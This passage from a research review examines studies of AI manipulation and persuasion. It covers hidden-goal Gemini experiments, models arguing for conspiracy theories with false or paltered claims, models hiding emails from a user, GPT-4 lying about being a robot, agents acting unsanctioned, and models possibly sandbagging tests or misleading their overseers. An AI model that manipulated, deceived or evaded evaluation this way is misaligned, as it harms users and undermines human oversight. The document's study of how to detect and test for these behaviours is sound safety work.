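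Participants began by rating their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments to farmers. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in the UK) between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, one that was more effective and one that had a lower risk of side effects.

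The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The control group had no contact with an AI and turned over cards that mostly argued for one side. The second group talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges. Gemini had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to oppose the policy, and instructions not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The third group talked to a version with the same kind of goal, but with instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

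Afterwards, everyone gave a second rating and had two chances to act on it. People in the policy experiments could sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. Investors could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a £1 bonus on their plan. People in the health experiments could ask to see a health adviser and spend some of their bonus on a few days' supply of the supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, the funds and the supplements, and told participants so at the end.

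To measure propensity, a second AI model checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the hidden goal. If cues were spread evenly, about 37% of people who received five replies from the goal-only version would have seen at least one cue, compared with 84% for the version instructed to manipulate. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true shares are likely to be lower.

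The 8.8% figure is arguably more worrying, because nobody had asked for manipulation and the instructions ruled out deception. But the most common cues included appeals to fear, and a count of cues can't show whether the fear was justified, as it could be when someone argues against closing a fire station by mentioning the risk of fires.

The researchers expressed efficacy as an odds ratio. If 20 of 100 people who read the cards switch sides, their odds of switching are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 40 of 100 people switch after a chat, their odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and the odds ratio is 0.67 divided by 0.25, or about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean the chat worked no better than the cards.

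| Subject | Firmer belief | Switched sides | Signed or sought advice | Gave up or risked money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Both chats beat the cards | Both chats beat the cards | Both chats beat the cards | No clear difference |
| Finance | Both chats beat the cards, and the manipulative one did best | Both chats beat the cards | No clear difference | Both chats beat the cards |
| Health | The goal-only chat did worse than the cards | Only the manipulative chat beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |

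In the policy conversations, instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies containing a manipulative cue, but the model with those instructions did no better on any of the four measures than the version without them. Overall, it had a clear advantage in only a few cases, such as getting people to switch supplements.

Some tactics may have backfired. Conversations with appeals to guilt or fear tended to be less successful, while those in which Gemini maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings tended to be more successful. Guilt may put people off, or the model may have used it when it was already failing. The correlations are exploratory. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

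The larger problem is that no group talked to a model that was open about its goal. The comparison with the cards shows that a conversation moves people more than a few printed arguments do, as we would expect from the earlier persuasion experiments. It doesn't show how much manipulation adds. Comparing the two chats comes closer to measuring that, but both versions hid their goal and used some of the tactics. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy because honest arguments may have produced much of the effect.

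Google DeepMind's summary of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), describes the work as a way to measure manipulation in the real world, but cautions that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it. The company has published the materials so that others can repeat the experiments. It plans to add sound, video and AI agents, and is looking for an ethical way to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

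### When the goal is a falsehood

Gemini's goals in these experiments were defensible, since a reasonable person could support either side of a policy or prefer either fund. A harder test of propensity is whether a model will argue for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then discussed the theory with a model instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

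The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The fourth used four newer models, and the researchers told these models that they could invent evidence. The table covers only the conversations in which the model was supposed to argue for the theory.

| Model | Change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Conversations in which the model argued for the theory | Its factual claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
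| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | 97% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

GPT-4o was about as good at creating a false belief as at removing one. When it argued against the theories, belief in them fell by 12.1 points without its safeguards and by 12.9 with them. The safeguards made almost no difference because the version with safeguards hardly ever refused.

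When the model misled people, they also rated its arguments as stronger and more informative and found it less adversarial. That may be because they had picked theories they partly believed, so the model had to contradict them only when it was honest.

A short instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the increase in belief by about two-thirds, while GPT-4o remained about as good at arguing against the theories. The smaller increase was partly due to conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory. In a sample of these, it often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in such conversations.

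Even when it did argue for the theory, the accurate version had only 64% of the ordinary version's effect. This is compatible with the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, because their experiment was about policy, where both sides have plenty of true facts to use. A false conspiracy theory has fewer, so a model that can't invent facts soon runs out of evidence.

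A model can mislead with accurate claims by leaving out context or putting two unrelated facts side by side, which researchers call paltering. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief more than Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro did, though the share of its claims that were false was about half of theirs. A fact-checker who tests each claim separately would miss much of this. Dana could miss it too if the shipping company's assistant told her, truthfully, that last year's contractor had caused no damage, but didn't mention that nobody had checked.

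GPT-5.2 behaved differently from the other newer models. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was told to argue for it, and refused in another 15.6%. It complied around a fifth of the time. This shows that a company can make a capable model much less willing to mislead people, but gives little evidence of how well GPT-5.2 could mislead them if someone trained away its reluctance. Anyone who wanted a model to produce propaganda could also use one of the other three.

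Willingness varies over time as well as between companies. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus almost always tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories when prompted to. They tried less often on plainly harmful topics. According to the article, later GPT and Claude models improved, while Gemini got worse. Claude's improvement evidently didn't extend to the theories in Costello and colleagues' experiment, where Claude Opus 4.6 was the most compliant of the four newer models.

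The damage was easy to undo, at least straight away. After the version without safeguards had argued for a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below where it started. But this worked because the researchers knew which claims were false and told participants that the model had misled them, and a voter or an official would rarely be told this.

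People were also reluctant to pass on what they had come to believe. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the proportion who would post in favour of the theory by 8.8 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Across the four models, arguing against the theories lowered that proportion by 23.9 points. This matters for the memetic cocoon, in which followers have to recruit other followers, because someone who privately believes a claim a bit more does not necessarily promote it.

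### Six tasks and no overall ranking

The evidence so far suggests that a model does not have a single level of manipulativeness that a company could measure before release. Gemini 3 Pro was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more likely to act on the health and policy conversations, even though their beliefs became firmer less often.

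Those differences are in efficacy. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested propensity by running 13,590 scenarios with six models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the older Llama 3.3 70B. The models dealt with other models or a scripted buyer, not with people.

| Task | What raised a model's score |
|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating by more than 10% how much it valued its share |
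| Debate | Moving three AI jurors at least 10 points towards a false position |
| Village | Keeping tokens for itself instead of paying into a common pool |
| Sales | Giving a buyer false or misleading answers about a product |
| Committee | Favouring one candidate because of a private connection |
| Inbox | Hiding emails on a certain topic from the user |

In each task, the researchers varied the instructions (from banning manipulation to permitting it), the size of the incentive, and how much the model needed to manipulate to succeed. They then ranked the six models on each task by how manipulative they were when permitted to manipulate, and compared the rankings.

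To compare two rankings, they used Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The average correlation across the ten pairs of the first five tasks was 0.055, and four of the ten were negative.

An invented example with four models shows what a correlation near zero does to a single score.

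| Model | Manipulation rate in sales | Manipulation rate in bargaining | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| D | 40% | 30% | 35% |

The ranks differ by 1, 2, 2 and 1, so Σd² is 10 and ρ is 1 − 60/60 = 0. If a shop chose C over B for its sales desk because C has the better average, C would mislead customers 1.5 times as often as B would. If a firm chose A for its negotiations because A has the best score, it would get twice as much manipulation as it would with C.

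The real models were just as inconsistent across tasks. Llama had the lowest rate of lying in the bargaining task, at 9.5%, but the highest rate of hiding emails. When permitted to manipulate, Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld almost all its tokens from the rest of the village but misled the buyer in only 19% of its answers.

The average of 0.055 is imprecise because it rests on only six models. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of six models would typically differ from zero by about 0.45, and an average of ten such correlations by about 0.14. So the result is strong evidence against a trait that governs manipulation everywhere, but the comparison could easily have missed a weak general tendency.

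The tasks also measure different things. Keeping tokens is selfish, but it doesn't require misleading anyone. The debate score depends on how well a model argues for a side the researchers assigned, which is closer to efficacy than to propensity. The committee score comes from a private rating the model gives before speaking to the others, so it shows bias rather than influence. We wouldn't expect a person's generosity, debating skill and honesty to be closely correlated either. The rankings might have been much more similar if all six tasks had measured lying to a customer.

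Zaman and colleagues found that what leads models to manipulate depends on what they can mislead others about. When a model could mislead others about its own aims or future actions, as in bargaining, its instructions and incentives mattered most. When it could misstate facts, what mattered most was how inconvenient the truth was. For example, a seller has little reason to lie about a good product, whatever its instructions, but would lose the sale by being honest about a defective one. The pattern also held in the inbox task, which the researchers added later and made predictions about in advance. But it rests on only six tasks, and in an analysis that accounts for this, the difference between the two types of task could be due to chance (p = 0.106).

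Incentives had the most effect when they were part of the rules. In the bargaining task, the researchers set one penalty so high that lying could never benefit a model, and five of the models almost stopped lying. Llama, the only one that doesn't reason at length before answering, hardly changed. Telling a model what its performance would be judged on had little effect on average, but in the inbox task, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded to the stated incentive about as much as they did to whether the instructions banned or permitted manipulation.

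That task is also the closest of the six to the threat models. The model sorted 20 emails for a product manager under a hidden instruction that emails on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, would count against its performance. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never hid these emails. Llama hid them at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than other emails even when told that the topic must never affect its decisions, and 72 points higher when allowed to let the topic affect them. An assistant that did this to Dana could file Omar's objections where she would never look, without having to work out what she thinks, earn her trust or talk to her.

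GPT-5.5 hid some of the emails when its instructions encouraged selfishness, but hid none when the instructions openly permitted manipulation. It may have treated this permission as a sign of a test. Zaman and colleagues did not measure whether the models treated the scenarios as tests. If they did, their behaviour in ordinary use could be better or worse than these scores suggest.

### Where the thresholds are

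Companies and governments still have to decide how much manipulative ability is too much. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. The latest version it lists, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), calls this threshold a "critical capability level". A model reaches that level if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, enough that we could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

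Before releasing a model that has reached the manipulation threshold, Google DeepMind has to produce a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The company also recommends protecting the model's weights against theft by criminals and insiders, though not with the strictest measures, because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself in other ways. It describes the threshold as exploratory and gives no figure for how large a change in belief counts as substantial.

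According to King, the card experiments are the foundation for testing models against this threshold. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter of about 15 pages on manipulation, including tests by outsiders. Its later chapter on safeguards against misuse covers cyberattacks and weapons but not manipulation, which suggests that this model had not reached the threshold either.

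A card is a weak baseline, however. Canvassers, advertisers and scam workers with scripts would still be at work without generative AI, so outperforming a card doesn't show that a model adds to the harm they already do. A comparison with human persuaders, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues made, would be more informative. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the current version, objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

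The rules also let the company consider what rival models can do. If a similar model with few safeguards is already available, releasing another adds little risk, so weaker safeguards may be acceptable. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold covers only misuse, meaning harm by people who use the model as a tool. It requires no extra safeguards while a model works inside the company. A separate level covers models that might undermine human control by getting around basic oversight. Persuading an overseer could count as getting around oversight, but the definition doesn't mention persuasion. A model that misled the company's own staff could therefore be covered by neither.

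OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its list of dangerous capabilities to track in April 2025. Its 2023 Preparedness Framework had listed four: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The revised framework covered severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that are also measurable, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo.

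OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to agree that manipulation usually does its harm slowly, but disagree about what follows from that. The conspiracy experiments give OpenAI's view some support, since a single conversation reversed the effect. But manipulation can also do sudden harm that is hard to undo. Correcting a false belief doesn't return a scam victim's savings, or retrieve a model's weights after an insider has let the model copy them to an outside server.

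The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most advanced models must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI signed the code, so it has to assess manipulation for European regulators even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

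Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code, like the Act, defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. They argue that tests before release should also count attempts, because a company can observe what its model says before anyone has come to harm. The code fits the threat models better than Google DeepMind's threshold in one respect, because it covers influence on high-stakes decision-makers as well as on large populations. It also gives particular attention to conversations of many turns, in which people may not notice the influence. But it sets no numerical limit, and lets each company choose its own tests and decide what result would be unacceptable.

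## Which measured skills would be warning signs?

The most useful warning signs would be two skills that hardly anyone has measured: getting people to make a sacrifice they have reason to refuse, and keeping several people committed to a joint plan. Researchers have better data on how well models ask questions, guess what people are hiding, and argue at human speed. These skills are less useful as warning signs because current models already have some of them, at least with a little help, and many threats don't depend on them.

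The European code lets each company choose its own tests for manipulation, so a company could test the wrong skill, get a good result, and still release a dangerous model.

### What a good warning sign needs

A skill is a useful warning sign only if some threat requires it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that companies replace their own loosely worded danger thresholds with a shared list of precursory capabilities, drawn up by standards bodies. A model that acquired one of these would still be a step away from the danger, and outsiders could more easily check whether a company had kept to its rules. But skill at natural conversation might not belong on the list as a precursor to romance scams, because scam compounds work from scripts, and a model that is bad at natural conversation could do the same.

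*AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, from TakeOverBench, a public tracker of dangerous capabilities, lists capabilities and states that a takeover of this kind becomes possible once AI systems have them. Even if that is right, an AI might be able to take over without some of them, so a low score on one would not rule out a takeover.

The test also has to take place in live conversation with real people, because a simulated target can be as misleading as the program in MindGames was. The choice of participants matters too. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, cites research in which models learned to single out vulnerable users, even when these made up only 2% of the total, and behaved well with everyone else. At that rate, a trial with 50 participants has a 36% chance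 of including no vulnerable users (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), in which case such a model would look harmless.

A low score means little unless the researchers have elicited the skill fully. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cyber security. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, could exploit only 5% of the software flaws of a certain kind in one benchmark. When another team gave it better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, and *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) also treats it as one.

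Tests of social skill may underestimate an AI system if they don't give it memory. In *Readable Minds* (2026), AI agents that played long sessions of poker built detailed models of their opponents, but only when they had persistent memory. An assistant that researchers test in a fresh chat might seem much worse at understanding Dana than it would after a month of her emails.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) suggests another check. The researchers asked models to guess hidden information, such as an opponent's secret card, and also looked for the answer in the models' internal activity. If a model's internal activity contains a more accurate guess than its reply, better prompting or training may bring out the skill.

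A high score should also reflect more than how much a model writes and how fast, but it is hard to design a test that ensures this. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some models down, matching the debaters' speed and message length, but the slowed models' conversations still averaged 6.4 turns and about 350 words, compared with 4.7 turns and 280 words for the coached debaters. The models also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, while the debaters made four or five. So even when a model only ties with a debater, part of its effect may come from saying more. In an analysis that held the number of claims constant, the humans were 1.4 points ahead of the models, though this could be chance (p = 0.07).

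A warning skill doesn't help if it appears too late. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the gap between the warning skill and the dangerous one may be shorter than the time between tests. Suppose the dangerous skill follows the warning skill by four months, and a company tests every six. If the warning skill is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, the dangerous skill will appear before the next test a third of the time. A single improvement, such as a better way of prompting, could also produce both skills at once.

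*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which studies abilities that appear suddenly during a model's training, sets a stricter standard by requiring a warning signal to have a measured lead time and a known false-alarm rate. Its method raised no alarms in 18 training runs designed so that the ability could not develop, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%. No test of social skill seems to have comparable figures.

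### Seven candidates

There seem to be no agreed danger levels for these skills, so the levels of concern in the table are rough judgements.

| Skill | Present reading | Reading that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out hidden beliefs and wants by asking | Against a program that volunteers nothing, o3 won 6% of games and people won 29%. With a helpful format, o1-preview won 80% of 20 games | A model does better than people against human targets who want to keep quiet |
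| Guessing concealed facts | Humans 53%, best frontier model about 57%, best fine-tuned model 74% | 70% or more on people and subjects unlike those in the model's training |
| Persuading at human speed and length | Level with coached debaters | A lead of 3 points or more with the same number of words and claims |
| Influence that grows over sessions | Attachment grows over a month. No clear measurement of growing influence on decisions | The same request succeeds clearly more often after 20 sessions than after one |
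| Getting strangers to start and continue a conversation | About 1 to 10% reply to campaign texts. No fair comparison with human writers | Several times as many long conversations as skilled human writers get from the same audience |
| Obtaining costly actions a person has reason to refuse | No measurement | Any clear rise above what an ordinary assistant gets, even one percentage point |
| Holding several people to a joint plan | Apparently no measurement | Groups with conflicting interests keep to the model's plan after comparing messages |

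Skill at asking questions is already close to the level of concern, since o1-preview beat the human score with only a change in reply format. The AI systems in the social deduction games that Gausen describes also got secrets out of people who had some reason to keep them. A test that combines the two is still missing. It would pay human targets a bonus for each preference they hide and require the model to use what it learns to change their choice.

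Guessing is a weaker sign, because a model often doesn't need to guess if it can ask. It is also hard to score. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a test based on Werewolf, a party game about hidden roles, in which models playing werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns. The other players were right about who was lying only about 52% of the time. But the scoring relied on the speakers' own reports of whether they were honest, and every player was a model. Good guessing would probably matter most when an AI has to choose whom to approach, for example which of 50 insiders is least likely to report a strange request.

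Persuasion at human speed matters more than it might seem, because nobody can deliver 300 words in a second on a phone call. The slowed models and the coached debaters differed by 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.7 points. A 3-point lead for the models would be well outside that margin. If the models also made no more claims than the debaters, the lead would need another explanation, and an obvious one would be that the models read people better.

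A single-session test can miss influence that takes time to develop. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer chatbot made people more likely to say goodbye to it after a month of conversations, but not after a single conversation. But influence can grow over time for reasons other than skill. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that how close people felt to an AI, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on how long they had used it than on whether it adapted to them. A good test would therefore need a comparison group that spends just as long with an ordinary chatbot.

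*Talk2AI* (2026) may already contain some of the data for this. In it, 770 Italian adults each discussed one topic with one model in four weekly sessions, and persuasion was measured after every session. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old, but the data could show whether influence grows at all.

The figures for strangers come from campaigns and the firms that work for them, and they don't show how many replies a good human writer would have got. Hackenburg and colleagues' slowed models kept conversations going longer than the debaters did, but the volunteers were paid to talk. A fairer test would send AI-written and human-written messages to randomly chosen people under the same sender's name. Skill at getting strangers to reply and keep talking matters mainly for outsiders.

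Actions that require people to give something up are much closer to what the threats require. The nearest evidence is weak, since the donations came from a £1 bonus. In the debate contest, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the groups of humans, but they gave up nothing by changing their minds.

Even a low success rate should count as a warning sign for this skill, because an AI that can approach 50 insiders may need only one of them to agree. But detecting small differences between low rates takes a large trial. If 1% of people grant an improper request from an ordinary assistant and 2% grant one from a more dangerous assistant, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies could find that many employees with real access, and people who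 only play the part of an employee have less reason to refuse.

Keeping several people committed to a plan is the skill AI has the fewest substitutes for, at least until machines can do those people's work. The closest tests of this skill don't involve people. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named game, has models play games of trust, betrayal and hidden roles, but only against other models. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a survey of public benchmarks, counted 642 questions on manipulation, persuasion and deception but none on colluding with other AI systems.

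A proper test might have a model work with four people who want different things and can show each other its messages. The four would have to carry out a plan over a week, during which one of them gets a better offer. Human mediators would work with other groups under the same conditions. With 100 groups for the model and 100 for the mediators, the test would need 800 participants, not counting the mediators.

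### What an alarm or a pass is worth

A test result changes the estimated probability that a model is dangerous, but it usually doesn't settle the question. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) treats test results as partial evidence in a network of linked probabilities.

Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 20% of the others. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

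| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not dangerous | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

A model that sets off an alarm has an 80 in 260 chance of being dangerous, or 31%. A model that passes has a 20 in 740 chance, or about 3%. Most alarms are false even though the test classifies 80% of models correctly, because there are nine times as many harmless models as dangerous ones. A 31% chance would justify further tests, and probably a delay, but most people would want more evidence before banning a model permanently.

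The 3% depends heavily on elicitation. In general, the chance of danger after a pass is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the share of models that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and f is the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags. Poor elicitation lowers s, because dangerous models fail to show what they can do.

| Share of dangerous models caught | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after a pass |
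|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 3% |
| 50% | 22% | 6% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 3% | 12% |

When the test catches only 20% of dangerous models, it flags them no more often than harmless ones, so a pass leaves the chance of danger unchanged at 10%. Barnett and Thiergart consider it a real possibility that dangerous models could recognise the test and deliberately do badly. The test might then catch fewer than 20% of them, in which case a pass would slightly raise the chance of danger. The table keeps the false alarm rate at 20% throughout, though poor elicitation would probably reduce that too.

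Passing a second test adds little reassurance if it uses the same prompts and tools as the first, because both tests will tend to miss the same models. If the two tests were independent and both as good as the original, passing both would lower the chance of danger to below 1%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability.

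For social skill, nobody knows the values of p, s and f. Researchers could estimate s by training some models to manipulate people, under tight security, and measuring what share of them a test catches. Estimating p is harder, and p strongly affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. If only 1% of models were dangerous, a model that set off an alarm would have about a 4% chance of being dangerous.

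### Watching what models do

Skill tests show what a model could do, so they need to be combined with records of what models have done. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose keeping such records by adapting a method that intelligence agencies used during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack, such as a build-up of troops. The method distinguishes an indicator, which is a development that would signal danger if it happened, from an indication, which is evidence that it has happened.

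They list seven indicators for loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. They count singling out vulnerable users as manipulation and recruiting people to help as acquiring resources. The indications then determine a warning level.

| Level | What observers have found |
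|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, measurable harm or signs of strategic concealment |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

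Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and a recent case suggests that observers might disagree about it. *What is 'Social Engineering?'*, from Straight Arrow News, reports that AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 tests that AISI ran on several models. Semafor reports that some of this activity was directed at real people. The tests were controlled, which suggests level 1, but those people had not agreed to take part.

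Some warning signs involve very little social skill. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 hired an online worker to solve one of the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The lie was simple, and the worker probably agreed to help mainly because of the payment. A test of whether GPT-4 could tell what people were thinking or feeling would have given no warning of this behavior.

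Unlike skill tests, incident records concern real behaviour, but they can come too late, since a system that has reached level 4 may already be in use everywhere. The experts who advised Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect that static tests will not be enough for the next generation of systems, and call for continuous monitoring after release. This seems right for trust and coalitions, because no company will delay a release for a year to observe a year-long relationship. But monitoring would intrude on people's privacy, because the evidence would be in their private conversations.

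### Could these signs mislead?

Teachers and mediators need most of these skills too. Slater and colleagues expect that planning for other people's beliefs will be essential to many useful assistants, such as one that shows a user current flight data so that she knows her friend's plane is late. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* calls AI persuasion a dual-use capability. If companies train most of their models to be good tutors, a test of asking skills might flag 60% of the harmless ones. A flagged model would then have a 13% chance of being dangerous, up from only 10% before the test.

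The objection is a good reason to give question-asking less weight as tutors improve. It applies less to a test of whether a model can get people to act against their own interests, because a good tutor doesn't need to do that. Mediators do hold several people to a plan, so a test of that skill should use a plan that serves the model's assigned goal but goes against the group's interests.

Slater and colleagues' results suggest another way to separate benign from manipulative uses of social skill. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to create a false belief, its odds of success were about a sixth of its odds when creating a true one. A model that improved sharply, and especially at creating false beliefs, would be more worrying than one that improved equally at both. People also find it harder to create false beliefs, so this gap does not prove good intentions.

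A more serious problem is that models already persuade people without these skills, so a low score may be falsely reassuring. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) propose that a company could argue that a model is safe because it lacks prerequisites for manipulation, including theory of mind. They consider this argument weaker than testing manipulation directly. o3's results in Moore and colleagues' experiments show how it could fail.

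A low score can still be evidence that a model would struggle with particular steps in manipulation or coalition-building. If a fully elicited model can't find out what a silent employee wants, it is less likely to win over that employee, even if it persuades many other people. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that tests can fail when they assess components separately and the danger comes from the combination. A model that reads people badly might do much better with a long memory, access to the company's email and several fake accounts. Developers should therefore test whether the whole system can bring about the outcome they fear, as well as testing each skill separately.

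Developers could also train a model for a published test. The code, data and a demonstration version of MindGames are public. Moore and colleagues generated the games with software, so it would be easy to produce new ones that no model has seen. But a model could still win the new games the same way, by asking what the target knows and wants and then revealing the two facts that matter. A high score from a model that had learned only this method would be a false alarm.

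A false pass would be worse, and companies have more reason to want one. If a high score led to restrictions, a developer could keep the score low by training its model to disclose facts before asking anything, as o3 already does. An outside tester with access to the model could check for this by briefly retraining it to ask first. Testers could also keep some versions of the test private and use human targets, who don't all respond to the same approach. Private tests are harder for outsiders to criticise, but testers could publish each version after they stop using it.
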